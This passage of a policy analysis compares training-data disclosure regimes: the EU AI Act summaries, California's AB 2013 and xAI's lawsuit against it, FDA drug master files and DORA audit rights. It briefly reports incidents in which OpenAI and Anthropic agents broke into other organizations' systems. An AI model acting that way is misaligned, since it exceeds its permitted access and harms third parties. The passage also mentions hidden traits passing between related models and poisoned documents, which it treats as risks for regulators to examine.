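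Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on up to 242 items, giving full, half or no credit for each and more weight to the important ones. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether readers can find and understand it. The Phi-4 document scored 33% for transparency. Its answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows the laws on personal information.

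A high grade means a provider filled in the template well, but the completed template may not tell an auditor much. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed data, earned a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness in the original study, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the template required relatively little from the company. A company that pays for all its data can disclose less than one that crawls the web. This may encourage licensing, but a safety auditor would learn less about the model.

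Of the 64 summaries the lab has graded so far, 15 received a B or better for transparency. The highest grade for any summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft was a C+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Midjourney, which has to give film studios a complete copy of its image and video data, received a D and a D+ for its public summary.

The lab could not find summaries for four newer IBM Granite models, even though IBM disclosed more about its data than any other company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and IBM may have published the information elsewhere or in another format. Neither Cursor nor Moonshot appears on any of the lab's lists, so the lists do not show whether either company owes a summary.

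The most obvious omissions have little to do with suppliers' contracts. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. A developer does not need a contract to crawl a public website, so a confidentiality clause is unlikely to explain the omission. Most providers also named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers cannot work out which pages a model might have been trained on. Some used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

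Those problems are violations or near-violations that the AI Office can correct, but the template allows licensors' names to stay secret. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned days after the template's release that the template might not deliver the accountability it promised. The paper came from Open Future, a European think tank that had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on an alternative. The Commission can revise the template in the light of experience, so it could require licensors' names without changing the law, provided it still took account of trade secrets as the Act's recitals require.

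### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary or for giving false information in response to a request. In serious cases it can also restrict a model or take it off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned this power in September after a question about OpenAI's agents.

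Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, under the title "Simple request for information". Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies included some that had published no summary and some that had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, how they monitor use of their models, and what access they give outside evaluators.

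According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but they don't risk a fine for not answering until the Commission has sent a second request. This could cause a dispute with a supplier whose contract permits only disclosures that the law "requires". Larkfield could argue that the first request was binding, but a cautious supplier might insist that Larkfield wait for the second.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, including the Hugging Face attack. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report from October. These may be the requests that Euractiv described in August, which covered similar subjects. Legal experts disagree about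 whether the Act applies to the incidents.

None of these reports mentions a request for a data license or joint development agreement, or a company refusing to answer because of a supplier's confidentiality clause. The companies' replies are confidential, so a refusal could have happened without becoming public.

The AI Office also has limited staff for detailed checks. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Tracing Heron's lineage through three developers would compete for staff time with the security incidents that prompted several of the first requests.

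If an investigation leads to a case, the accused company will want to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft EU rules from October would give companies access to the case file only through outside advisers. This resembles the attorneys'-eyes-only tier in US lawsuits. If the AI Office had obtained the partner's training records while investigating Heron, Larkfield's outside lawyers might be able to read them, but its own engineers could not.

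## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

The European template lets developers keep their licensors' names secret. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish the "sources or owners" of their training datasets, but it does not define how specific these disclosures must be. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the state cannot constitutionally force it to publish trade secrets.

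### What a developer must post

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. It covers free and paid systems released on or after January 1, 2022. Before releasing a new system or a major update, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with public weights, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It does exempt certain systems for security, aircraft operation and national defense.

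Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists the 12 items that the summary must cover:

- the datasets' sources or owners, and whether the developer purchased or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material or is entirely in the public domain
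- whether it includes personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The list does not include prices, copies of licenses or the name of a base model. A developer must disclose that it used synthetic data but need not name the model that generated it. Cursor would probably have counted as a developer when it released Composer 2 in March 2026, because it had substantially modified Kimi K2.5, but AB 2013 did not expressly require Cursor to name Kimi.

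### How an undefined summary affects confidentiality clauses

The legislature did not define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point". Larkfield could therefore treat its newspaper archive as one dataset and name the newspaper group, or combine all its news text into one dataset and describe it as "licensed news articles".

That choice could determine whether Larkfield breaks its contract. Suppose its license forbids it to reveal the deal except where the law requires disclosure. Larkfield may publish the newspaper's name if AB 2013 requires it, but if a general description is enough, the exception does not apply and publishing the name could breach the license. A developer with strict contracts therefore has good reason to choose the vaguest wording that California will accept.

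It is not yet clear how vague the training data summaries required by AB 2013 can be. In January 2026, Goodwin found no official guidance on what an adequate summary must disclose and what a developer may withhold as a trade secret. The law sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

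### The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems together. Anthropic's is longer and goes through the items one by one. The table compares their main answers, using Goodwin's account of Anthropic's document and the passages that Johnston quotes in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

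| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, third-party partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet content, third-party providers, labeling services, users who opted in |
| Purchased or licensed | Data "that we partner with third parties to access" | Data obtained "through commercial arrangements" |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
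| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Intellectual property | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Some data may be subject to others' rights, and some is in the public domain |
| Personal and aggregate consumer information | Possibly both | Possibly both |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Includes tools that obscure sensitive data |
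| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model for public data; continuing for other data |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

xAI posted a summary the day after it sued. It also describes its sources in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. None of the three companies appears to name a licensor, a data vendor or a base model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not even state clearly whether they bought data, licensed it or did both.

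Contracts do not explain all of this vagueness. In December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer told California legislators about the company's contract with the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have needed the news agency's permission to repeat its name in the summary.

Johnston argues that Anthropic's summary also seems to omit the printed books the company bought and scanned. Court records had already made that program public, so a supplier's confidentiality clause is unlikely to explain the omission. Johnston also considers Anthropic's figure of "billions" of tokens far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. He still thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best of the three.

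Some companies disclose a little more about lineage. In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), Inflection AI acknowledges using "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that another model contributed to its training. OpenAI gives more information in Europe, where the template covers lineage. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one.

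### xAI's three constitutional claims

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued.

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. If rivals learned its sources, they could acquire any they lacked. For example, a developer of a legal model might have found useful material on a website less obvious than the courts' own. As evidence that it protects such information, xAI cites its employees' confidentiality agreements and its limits on who can open the data. This part of its case concerns its own secrets rather than promises it made to suppliers.

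The speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which can protect a company from having to publish facts it would rather withhold. Under strict scrutiny, the test xAI favors, AB 2013 would survive only if it served a compelling purpose and was closely fitted to it. xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs and have little use for a list of datasets.

Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow because a developer cannot tell whether the summary should be "100 words or 100 pages", or whether "yes" is a sufficient answer about intellectual property. This uncertainty could lead a cautious company to publish more than the law requires.

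The vagueness claim makes the property claim harder to prove. If AB 2013 requires only a few general sentences, xAI may be able to comply without revealing a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company with an unusual method for filtering data, which could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

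### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* and contracts older than the law

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main precedent on whether compelled disclosure of a trade secret counts as a taking of property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosure would be a taking depended largely on what Monsanto could expect under the law when it submitted the data.

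| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA had to protect data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could disclose health and safety data | No, because Monsanto knew this and still chose to apply |

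The middle of the three periods is the most helpful comparison for xAI. The company says it began developing models in the spring of 2023, months before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and expected state and federal trade secret law to protect its secrets. That argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released after the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024.

The question is closer for the older models. California never promised to keep descriptions of training data secret, and in *Monsanto* a general federal ban on officials disclosing trade secrets did not count as such a promise. Hattingh adds that a company in a new industry should expect regulation. But Monsanto could choose whether to submit its data, while xAI had already released Grok-1 when the bill was introduced and could not undo the release.

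Courts weigh these expectations together with the economic harm and the nature and purpose of the government's action. A disclosure law can fail this test, as in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), where a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, brand by brand. But a general description of training data would reveal much less than a complete ingredient list, which could help a rival copy a cigarette.

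If Larkfield signed its newspaper license in 2023, the newspaper might have a more sympathetic claim than xAI, because it sells no AI system and never chose to enter the market that AB 2013 regulates. The deal would no longer be secret if Larkfield had to name the newspaper.

However, Larkfield's promise of secrecy would not bind California. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), the Supreme Court held that private contract terms could not defeat an otherwise valid federal regulation. If the license allowed disclosures required by law, that would also show the newspaper had foreseen that a law might require one. AB 2013 would still leave the price and other terms secret, and those are probably worth more to a competitor than the newspaper's name. A supplier that signed after September 2024 would have an even weaker claim, since the law was already public.

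The Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI argues that California provides no way to obtain compensation, so the court should stop the state from enforcing its law.

### Why the court refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, one of the requirements for an injunction, but he did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

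California argued that xAI lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Bernal disagreed in his order because xAI had published only a limited summary and California would not rule out enforcement (PPC Land, 2026).

On the property claim, the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's description of its datasets too general. The company had acknowledged that AI developers use many of the same datasets. It had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could try to fix this later by describing particular datasets to him under seal.

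xAI came closest on speech. Bernal concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and so he applied intermediate scrutiny. This test requires California to show that AB 2013 directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He rejected the argument that no consumer could use the information, but said he needed more evidence on whether the law goes too far. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction.

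Bernal also found the vagueness claim premature. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left open whether a developer that licenses or incorporates another company's system must describe that system's training data, because xAI had not alleged that it used such a system. A developer that, like Larkfield, bought its base model would need an answer to that question.

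### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI appealed on March 17, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from a policy group that supports the law. The company, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

Supporters of AB 2013 want the court to use a more lenient test than Bernal did. In a brief supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues that a state may require plain facts about a product if the burden is reasonable. It emphasizes that developers do not have to publish datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

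The judges heard arguments on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, since AB 2013 does not limit the summary to the 12 items. The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court, but developers must still post summaries.

The Ninth Circuit could also uphold AB 2013's question about copyright but not the one about sources, which would leave Larkfield with no legal duty to cite if it named the newspaper. The court took a similar approach to California's climate disclosure rules in November. It let the state require companies to report some greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

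### AB 412 and the missing-records objection

Even a detailed summary under AB 2013 might not show an illustrator whether a developer had used a particular drawing. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a stricter bill in February 2025 to give copyright owners that information. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let owners sue a developer that failed to give them the required list or notice. They could have claimed $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal fees.

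Opponents objected that developers often lack the necessary records. A company that crawls billions of web pages may know each page's address but not who owns its text and pictures. Meta's difficulty in identifying Entrepreneur Media's works suggests that the objection has some basis. Searching for this information might be especially expensive for small developers.

The bill's supporters replied that creators cannot enforce their rights without knowing whether a developer used their work, and that the developer can find this out much more easily. Missing records are a better excuse for old models than for new ones, because a developer that knows about the duty in advance can start keeping records. IBM already tracks the exact documents it uses for training. But better records would solve only part of the problem, because a developer that knows which documents it used may not know who owns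 the copyrights.

The Assembly passed AB 412 in 2025, but the Senate put off its decision until 2026. The bill apparently had not become law by late November 2026, when Popular AI was still directing creators to the summaries under AB 2013.

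## Drug master files: suppliers that disclose only to the regulator

California and the European Union both require the company that sells an AI model to describe material it got from suppliers. In drug regulation, a company that makes a drug's active ingredient can send its confidential manufacturing process directly to the regulator, without showing it to the drug maker that buys the ingredient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this submission a drug master file.

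The procedure comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.420. According to FindLaw's text, one purpose of the file is to let other companies rely on the supplier's information "without the holder having to disclose the information to the person". No law requires a supplier to file, but a drug maker needs to show the FDA that its ingredient is suitable, so a supplier that wants customers has to reveal its process to them or to the agency.

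### From the supplier's file to the drug's approval

A drug master file describes the supplier's production steps, raw materials, tests and plants. For each customer, the supplier signs a letter of authorization that identifies the file, the customer and the information the customer may rely on. The supplier sends this letter to the FDA, and the customer includes a copy in its application to sell the drug. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the FDA will not review the file without the letter. A company needs a letter even when it cites its own file.

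The FDA normally reviews a file only when an application relies on it. It then decides whether the information supports that particular drug, and never approves the file itself. The same ingredient can be acceptable in one product but not in another, because the acceptable level of an impurity depends partly on the maximum daily dose (Skoda, 2026, *Factors that Can Facilitate Assessment of Type II Drug Master Files (DMFs)*).

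If reviewers find a defect in a supplier's file, they send the details only to the supplier. They tell the drug maker that the file needs more information and identify the general subject, according to FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989). A drug maker might learn that the problem concerns impurities but not which production step causes them. When the supplier responds, it should send its customers a copy of the cover letter so they know it has addressed the problem.

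A supplier that changes its file must notify every authorized customer in writing. The FDA advises sending this notice well before the change, because customers may need to update their own applications. The supplier should also report once a year on what has changed and who may cite the file. If it stops reporting, the FDA can close the file.

The FDA can also inspect the plants listed in a file. Under commitments proposed for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, the FDA would tell the drug maker when an inspection found problems that could prevent approval. The drug maker could attend a meeting about those problems only with the plant's written permission.

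The wording of a supplier's letter can determine which plants the FDA considers when it reviews a customer's application. Johnson gives the example of a supplier with two plants, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The FDA rejects the application of a customer that buys only from the inspected plant, because it assumes that a customer uses every plant in the file. The supplier solves the problem by rewriting the letter to name the plant the customer uses.

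### What a European applicant may read

The European equivalent is the active substance master file. The supplier must divide it into an applicant's part and a restricted part, and a letter of access lets the authorities assess both. The table gives the main divisions in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018).

| Subject | Applicant's part | Restricted part |
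|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Every manufacturer, including testing sites and makers of intermediate chemicals | Nothing further |
| Manufacturing process | A flow chart and short description | Detailed steps, such as temperatures and reaction conditions |
| Raw materials | Nothing | How the supplier controls them |
| Evidence that the process works reliably | Usually nothing | The supplier's validation data |
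| Finished ingredient | Quality limits, test methods, batch results and stability data | Some of the reasoning behind the quality limits |

The supplier decides what to restrict, but the authorities can overrule it and ask it to move information into the applicant's part. The applicant must know enough to take full responsibility for the ingredient's quality, but it must keep its part confidential, so the public sees neither that part nor the restricted one.

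Some US suppliers divide their files similarly, although 21 CFR 314.420 does not require it. *Common Deficiencies for ANDAs and Supplements* (Simonian, 2025), a presentation from the drug maker Apotex, lists defects in the "closed portion" of a supplier's file among the common problems with generic drug applications. The applicant cannot correct these defects because it cannot read that portion.

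### Deficient files and delayed approvals

In 2019, an FDA official reported that reviewers found 98% of drug master files inadequate on first review (Chia, 2019, in *GDUFA II Update and DMF Strategies to Support First-Cycle Approvals*). Most of these files needed two or three rounds of review before they were adequate. A supplier can also delay its customers by changing a file late in the FDA's review.

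Drug applicants often did not know which plants their suppliers used. Chia compared 1,842 generic drug applications with the supplier files they cited, and 294 of the applications (16%) omitted at least one plant. Almost half of the 409 missing plants were testing sites. Chia attributes the omissions to communication problems between suppliers and applicants. Many of them probably did not stem from a need for secrecy, since a plant's name is seldom the most valuable part of a manufacturing process.

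A supplier may also leave its own contractors out of the file. *Common Deficiencies in Drug Master Files (DMFs)* (Green, 2025) lists missing contractors and missing details about the makers of intermediate chemicals among the common defects. The FDA could therefore have a supplier's confidential file and still not know everyone who helped make the ingredient.

These defects cause a modest share of the most serious rejections. Yuan (2025), in *Common Quality Major Deficiencies in ANDAs*, counted 429 major deficiencies in the FDA's first-round rejections of generic drugs in fiscal year 2023. Problems with the active ingredient made up 9% of them, and 82% of those came from suppliers' files, or about 32 deficiencies (7% of the total). Problems with manufacturing plants were much more common, and some of those plants may have belonged to suppliers.

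Drug makers complain that they learn too little about deficiencies in their suppliers' files. The Indian company Aurobindo said the FDA sometimes told it that a deficiency existed but not what it was (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry wants more transparency, dedicated program for complex generics in GDUFA IV*). Aurobindo asked for a general category, such as stability data or manufacturing, which is close to what the FDA's 1989 guideline already promises. An industry group said the agency sometimes discussed a deficiency with the supplier but told the applicant late or not at all (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Combo products, drug industry groups seek more clarity about cross-center master file guidance*). The group suggested telling the applicant within a day and giving it the supplier's deadline, neither of which would require the FDA to reveal a secret.

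### Responsibility for an ingredient the buyer cannot examine

A European drug maker remains responsible for assessing contamination even when confidentiality prevents it from reading its supplier's information, according to *Nitrosamine contamination*, an article on drug manufacturing rules. PharmTech's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* reports that this confidentiality can significantly hamper the assessment.

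The contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. In November 2011 the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making the active ingredient without adequately checking whether it could create cancer-causing impurities. In June 2018 a customer reported an unknown substance in the ingredient, later identified as NDMA, a probable human carcinogen (BioPharm International). Recalls affected hundreds of European marketing authorizations, according to Citeline's *Impure valsartan API prompts recalls in EU*.

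Zhejiang Huahai concluded that only one of its processes had caused the NDMA contamination. The FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process and called the company's investigation inadequate.

Secrecy was probably not the main cause, since the supplier knew its own process and still missed the danger. Customers who could see the full process might have missed it too. But only the supplier and the regulators could have checked the confidential details for the problem, and the customer that reported it had to find it by testing the ingredient.

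Regulators restrict this arrangement for biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies. The European procedure excludes biological active substances. In the United States, a biologics license application generally may not rely on a master file for information about the active substance, although FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* keeps an exception for certain older products. Living cells make these medicines, and a small change in the process can alter the product in ways that tests may not detect. The company responsible for the medicine therefore needs to understand the process.

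### A supplier file for Heron's transcripts

A similar system for AI could let an authority examine training data that a developer's suppliers will not show the developer. Hausenloy and colleagues have proposed mandatory disclosure to a third-party evaluator, which would partly achieve this because it covers data vendors. The following scheme is a hypothetical adaptation of the drug master file, not part of their proposal.

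Suppose the vendor that sold Larkfield its earnings call transcripts filed its provenance records with an AI authority. The file would cover who recorded each call, what rights the vendor bought and how it cleaned the text. The vendor would permit the authority to use the file when reviewing Heron, and Larkfield would cite the file's number in its own documentation. If some recordings lacked a license, the authority would send the details to the vendor and tell Larkfield only that the file had a problem with rights. The developer of Heron's base model could file its training records in the same way.

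This would need a law that gave both companies a reason to take part. The FDA has strong leverage because it can refuse to approve a drug without adequate information about its ingredients. The European AI Office does not approve models before release, and it cannot request records from the transcript vendor. A law could require Larkfield to document all its major training sources, directly or by citing a supplier's file. A vendor that refused to file would then risk losing customers, as a drug ingredient supplier would.

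Voluntary filing would not release a vendor from a promise of secrecy to its own sources, because only a legal duty to file could trigger the compelled-disclosure exception. Each source could instead submit its own file for the vendor to cite, just as drug suppliers can cite the files of their own suppliers. But these chains can cause delays. Chia's list of major deficiencies includes reliance on another file that is inadequate or that the FDA has not reviewed.

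The authority would also need stable identifiers. A drug supplier can submit a computer file that, according to Skoda, gives unambiguous information about a chemical's structure. For a dataset, the closest equivalent might be a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. Larkfield could calculate the hash of the transcripts it received, and the authority could compare it with the hash of the vendor's file. A match would show that both companies were describing the same data, and Larkfield would not have to see the vendor's records.

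Changing a single comma in a transcript would produce a different hash, so Larkfield would have to calculate the hash before filtering the data and then record what it removed. A copy of the model weights stored at lower numerical precision would also have a different hash from the original, so the authority would need to record which earlier model each version came from. The authority also could not use hashes to detect a dataset that Larkfield had left out of its documentation.

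Reviewing these files would take specialized staff. Industry fees paid for 81% of the FDA's generic drug program in 2024, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fee for a drug master file is $102,584 in fiscal year 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A large AI developer could easily afford that for a base model, but a small archive might earn less from its license. An AI authority would also have to decide how many poisoned documents or leaked test questions made a dataset unacceptable, whereas FDA reviewers can compare an impurity with established limits.

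Finally, the authority would need a trigger for reviewing a supplier's file, which could be a developer's plan to release a model above a certain size, a company's high-risk use of the model, or a serious incident. Starting the review only at release could be too slow. The FDA's standard schedule for a generic drug application is 10 months, according to Chia's presentation. Cursor released a new version two months after Composer 2. An AI authority might therefore review widely used datasets in advance and let several developers cite the same file.

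The FDA offers a limited form of early review, but few suppliers use it. *GDUFA III Impact on DMF Assessment* (Perera, 2025) reports that the agency expected about 80 files a year to qualify but received only 12 requests in fiscal year 2023 and nine in 2024. The agency has proposed widening eligibility, according to RAPS's *GDUFA IV commitment letter outlines key changes to program*.

Even a general notice could reveal too much about an AI model's lineage. Suppose the authority learned from two confidential files that Heron and the partner's model shared a base. If it told Larkfield to test for traits that pass between related models, Larkfield could guess which base the partner used, since it knows its own. The authority could avoid this by requiring the test whenever a developer trains on another model's outputs, whether or not the two models share a base.

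Correcting a supplier's mistake would also be harder in AI. A drug maker can switch suppliers for its next batch, but Larkfield could not simply remove the transcripts from a model it had already trained. If Larkfield received notice that the vendor had lacked rights to some recordings, it might have to negotiate a new license or retrain Heron.

The limits on biological medicines suggest a more basic objection. If only the authority knew the partner model's history, Larkfield would be responsible for Heron without knowing which traits to test for. Larkfield could inspect the material it bought and still miss the risk, because hidden traits can pass through harmless-looking text. A divided file like Europe's would suit this case better. Larkfield could read the names of earlier models, while the detailed training methods would stay in the restricted part.

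## Audit rights in financial regulation

A drug master file lets a supplier disclose a secret only to the regulator, not to the customer. Financial law is more often meant to remove the obstacle to inspection. European rules require banks to include audit rights in certain technology contracts. One US statute lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege. Another can lead to a ban on trading in foreign companies' shares if US inspectors cannot examine their auditors' files.

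### Contracts that must allow inspection

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. It entered into force in January 2023 and has applied since January 17, 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*.

Article 30 lists the terms a financial firm must include in its contracts with technology suppliers. The strongest terms apply only when the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as processing payments. The contract must then give the financial firm, anyone it appoints and its regulators "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. Advisera's *Article 30* states that other contractual arrangements must not impede or limit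 the use of these rights.

That condition deals directly with confidentiality clauses. Suppose a bank used Heron to watch for bad news about its borrowers, and this counted as a critical function. Larkfield could not promise the bank unrestricted access and then withhold a relevant file because of a promise to the newspaper. But Article 30 governs only the contract between the bank and Larkfield and does not cancel the newspaper's license, so Larkfield would have to break one promise or persuade the newspaper to change the license.

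A formal demand from the bank's regulator would probably trigger the compelled-disclosure exception in that license. The bank's own audit might not, because Article 30 requires the contract but does not itself require the disclosure.

Article 30 grants access so that the bank can monitor the supplier's performance. The bank's auditors could therefore ask how Larkfield tests updates or whether Heron would stay online during a cyberattack. They would have a weaker case for reading the newspaper license, unless losing it could interrupt the service.

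### Subcontractors, shared audits and certificates

Under Article 30, a contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service. Supplementary rules that took effect in July 2025 also require subcontractors to give the financial firm and its regulators the same access and inspection rights as the main supplier. These rules could cover a cloud company that ran Heron for Larkfield. They probably would not cover the newspaper, which sold Larkfield training material but provides no service to the bank.

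Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* requires contracts to include rights to obtain information, inspect and audit. It also allows pooled audits, in which a bank shares one inspection with other customers of the same supplier. An AI developer might prefer pooled audits to separate ones because fewer people would see its secrets.

A bank may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports. For critical functions, however, it cannot rely on them alone indefinitely and must keep the right to conduct its own audit. IBM's ISO 42001 certificate could therefore support a bank's review of an IBM model but not permanently replace it.

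Article 30 has some exceptions. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the bank and the supplier may agree on another form of assurance. Very small financial firms may hand their audit rights to an independent party that the supplier appoints, according to The Art of Service's *DORA Art. 30*. This saves money but lets the supplier choose its own inspector.

There is little public evidence of how these rights have worked since January 2025, partly because banks rarely publish their audits of suppliers. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors used a separate power in DORA to designate 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can request information from these companies and inspect them without relying on a bank's contract.

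A question sent to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, calls the "unrestricted" wording "very troublesome" and suggests that it conflicts with a Finnish law on communications services. If it does, the parties cannot fix the conflict by rewriting their contract, because the supplier still has to obey the Finnish law.

An AI law could copy Article 30 of DORA by allowing developers to buy training data or base models only under contracts that give auditors access. Like DORA, it would need to cover existing contracts. But developers might lack the bargaining power that makes the European rule effective. Financial firms need authorization to operate, and a supplier that refuses audit rights could lose most of the EU's financial sector as customers. Larkfield has no operating license to lose, and the newspaper could sell its archive to developers the law doesn't cover.

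### Giving privileged papers to a bank supervisor

An inspector may also want papers covered by attorney–client privilege. Unlike a confidentiality clause, this privilege can keep a lawyer's advice out of discovery. If Larkfield's lawyer wrote a memo on whether the transcript license allowed AI training, the memo would probably be privileged, but the license itself would not be, however strict its confidentiality terms.

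In most US courts, a company that shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from others. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 Ninth Circuit decision holding that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large". A developer facing copyright lawsuits has good reason not to give a regulator its lawyers' assessment of its training data, since the plaintiffs could then demand the same document.

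Under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives information to a banking supervisor during an examination can still assert any privilege it has over that information against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between making a mandatory disclosure and protecting the privilege.

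Lawyers disagree about whether supervisors can demand privileged papers. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's in-house lawyers and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. Whichever view is right, the statute protects the bank's privilege if the bank hands the papers over.

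The statute does not release a bank from its contracts. If a bank gave an examiner a supplier's confidential price list and the supplier sued for breach, the bank would still need the compelled-disclosure exception or another legal defense.

The protection also depends on which agency receives the papers. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update* describes doubt about whether it covered papers given to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new bank supervisor that an earlier version of the statute did not name. The bureau argued that Congress had meant to give it the same authority as the older supervisors, and Congress later added it by name. An AI law would have to name the agency that receives developers' papers.

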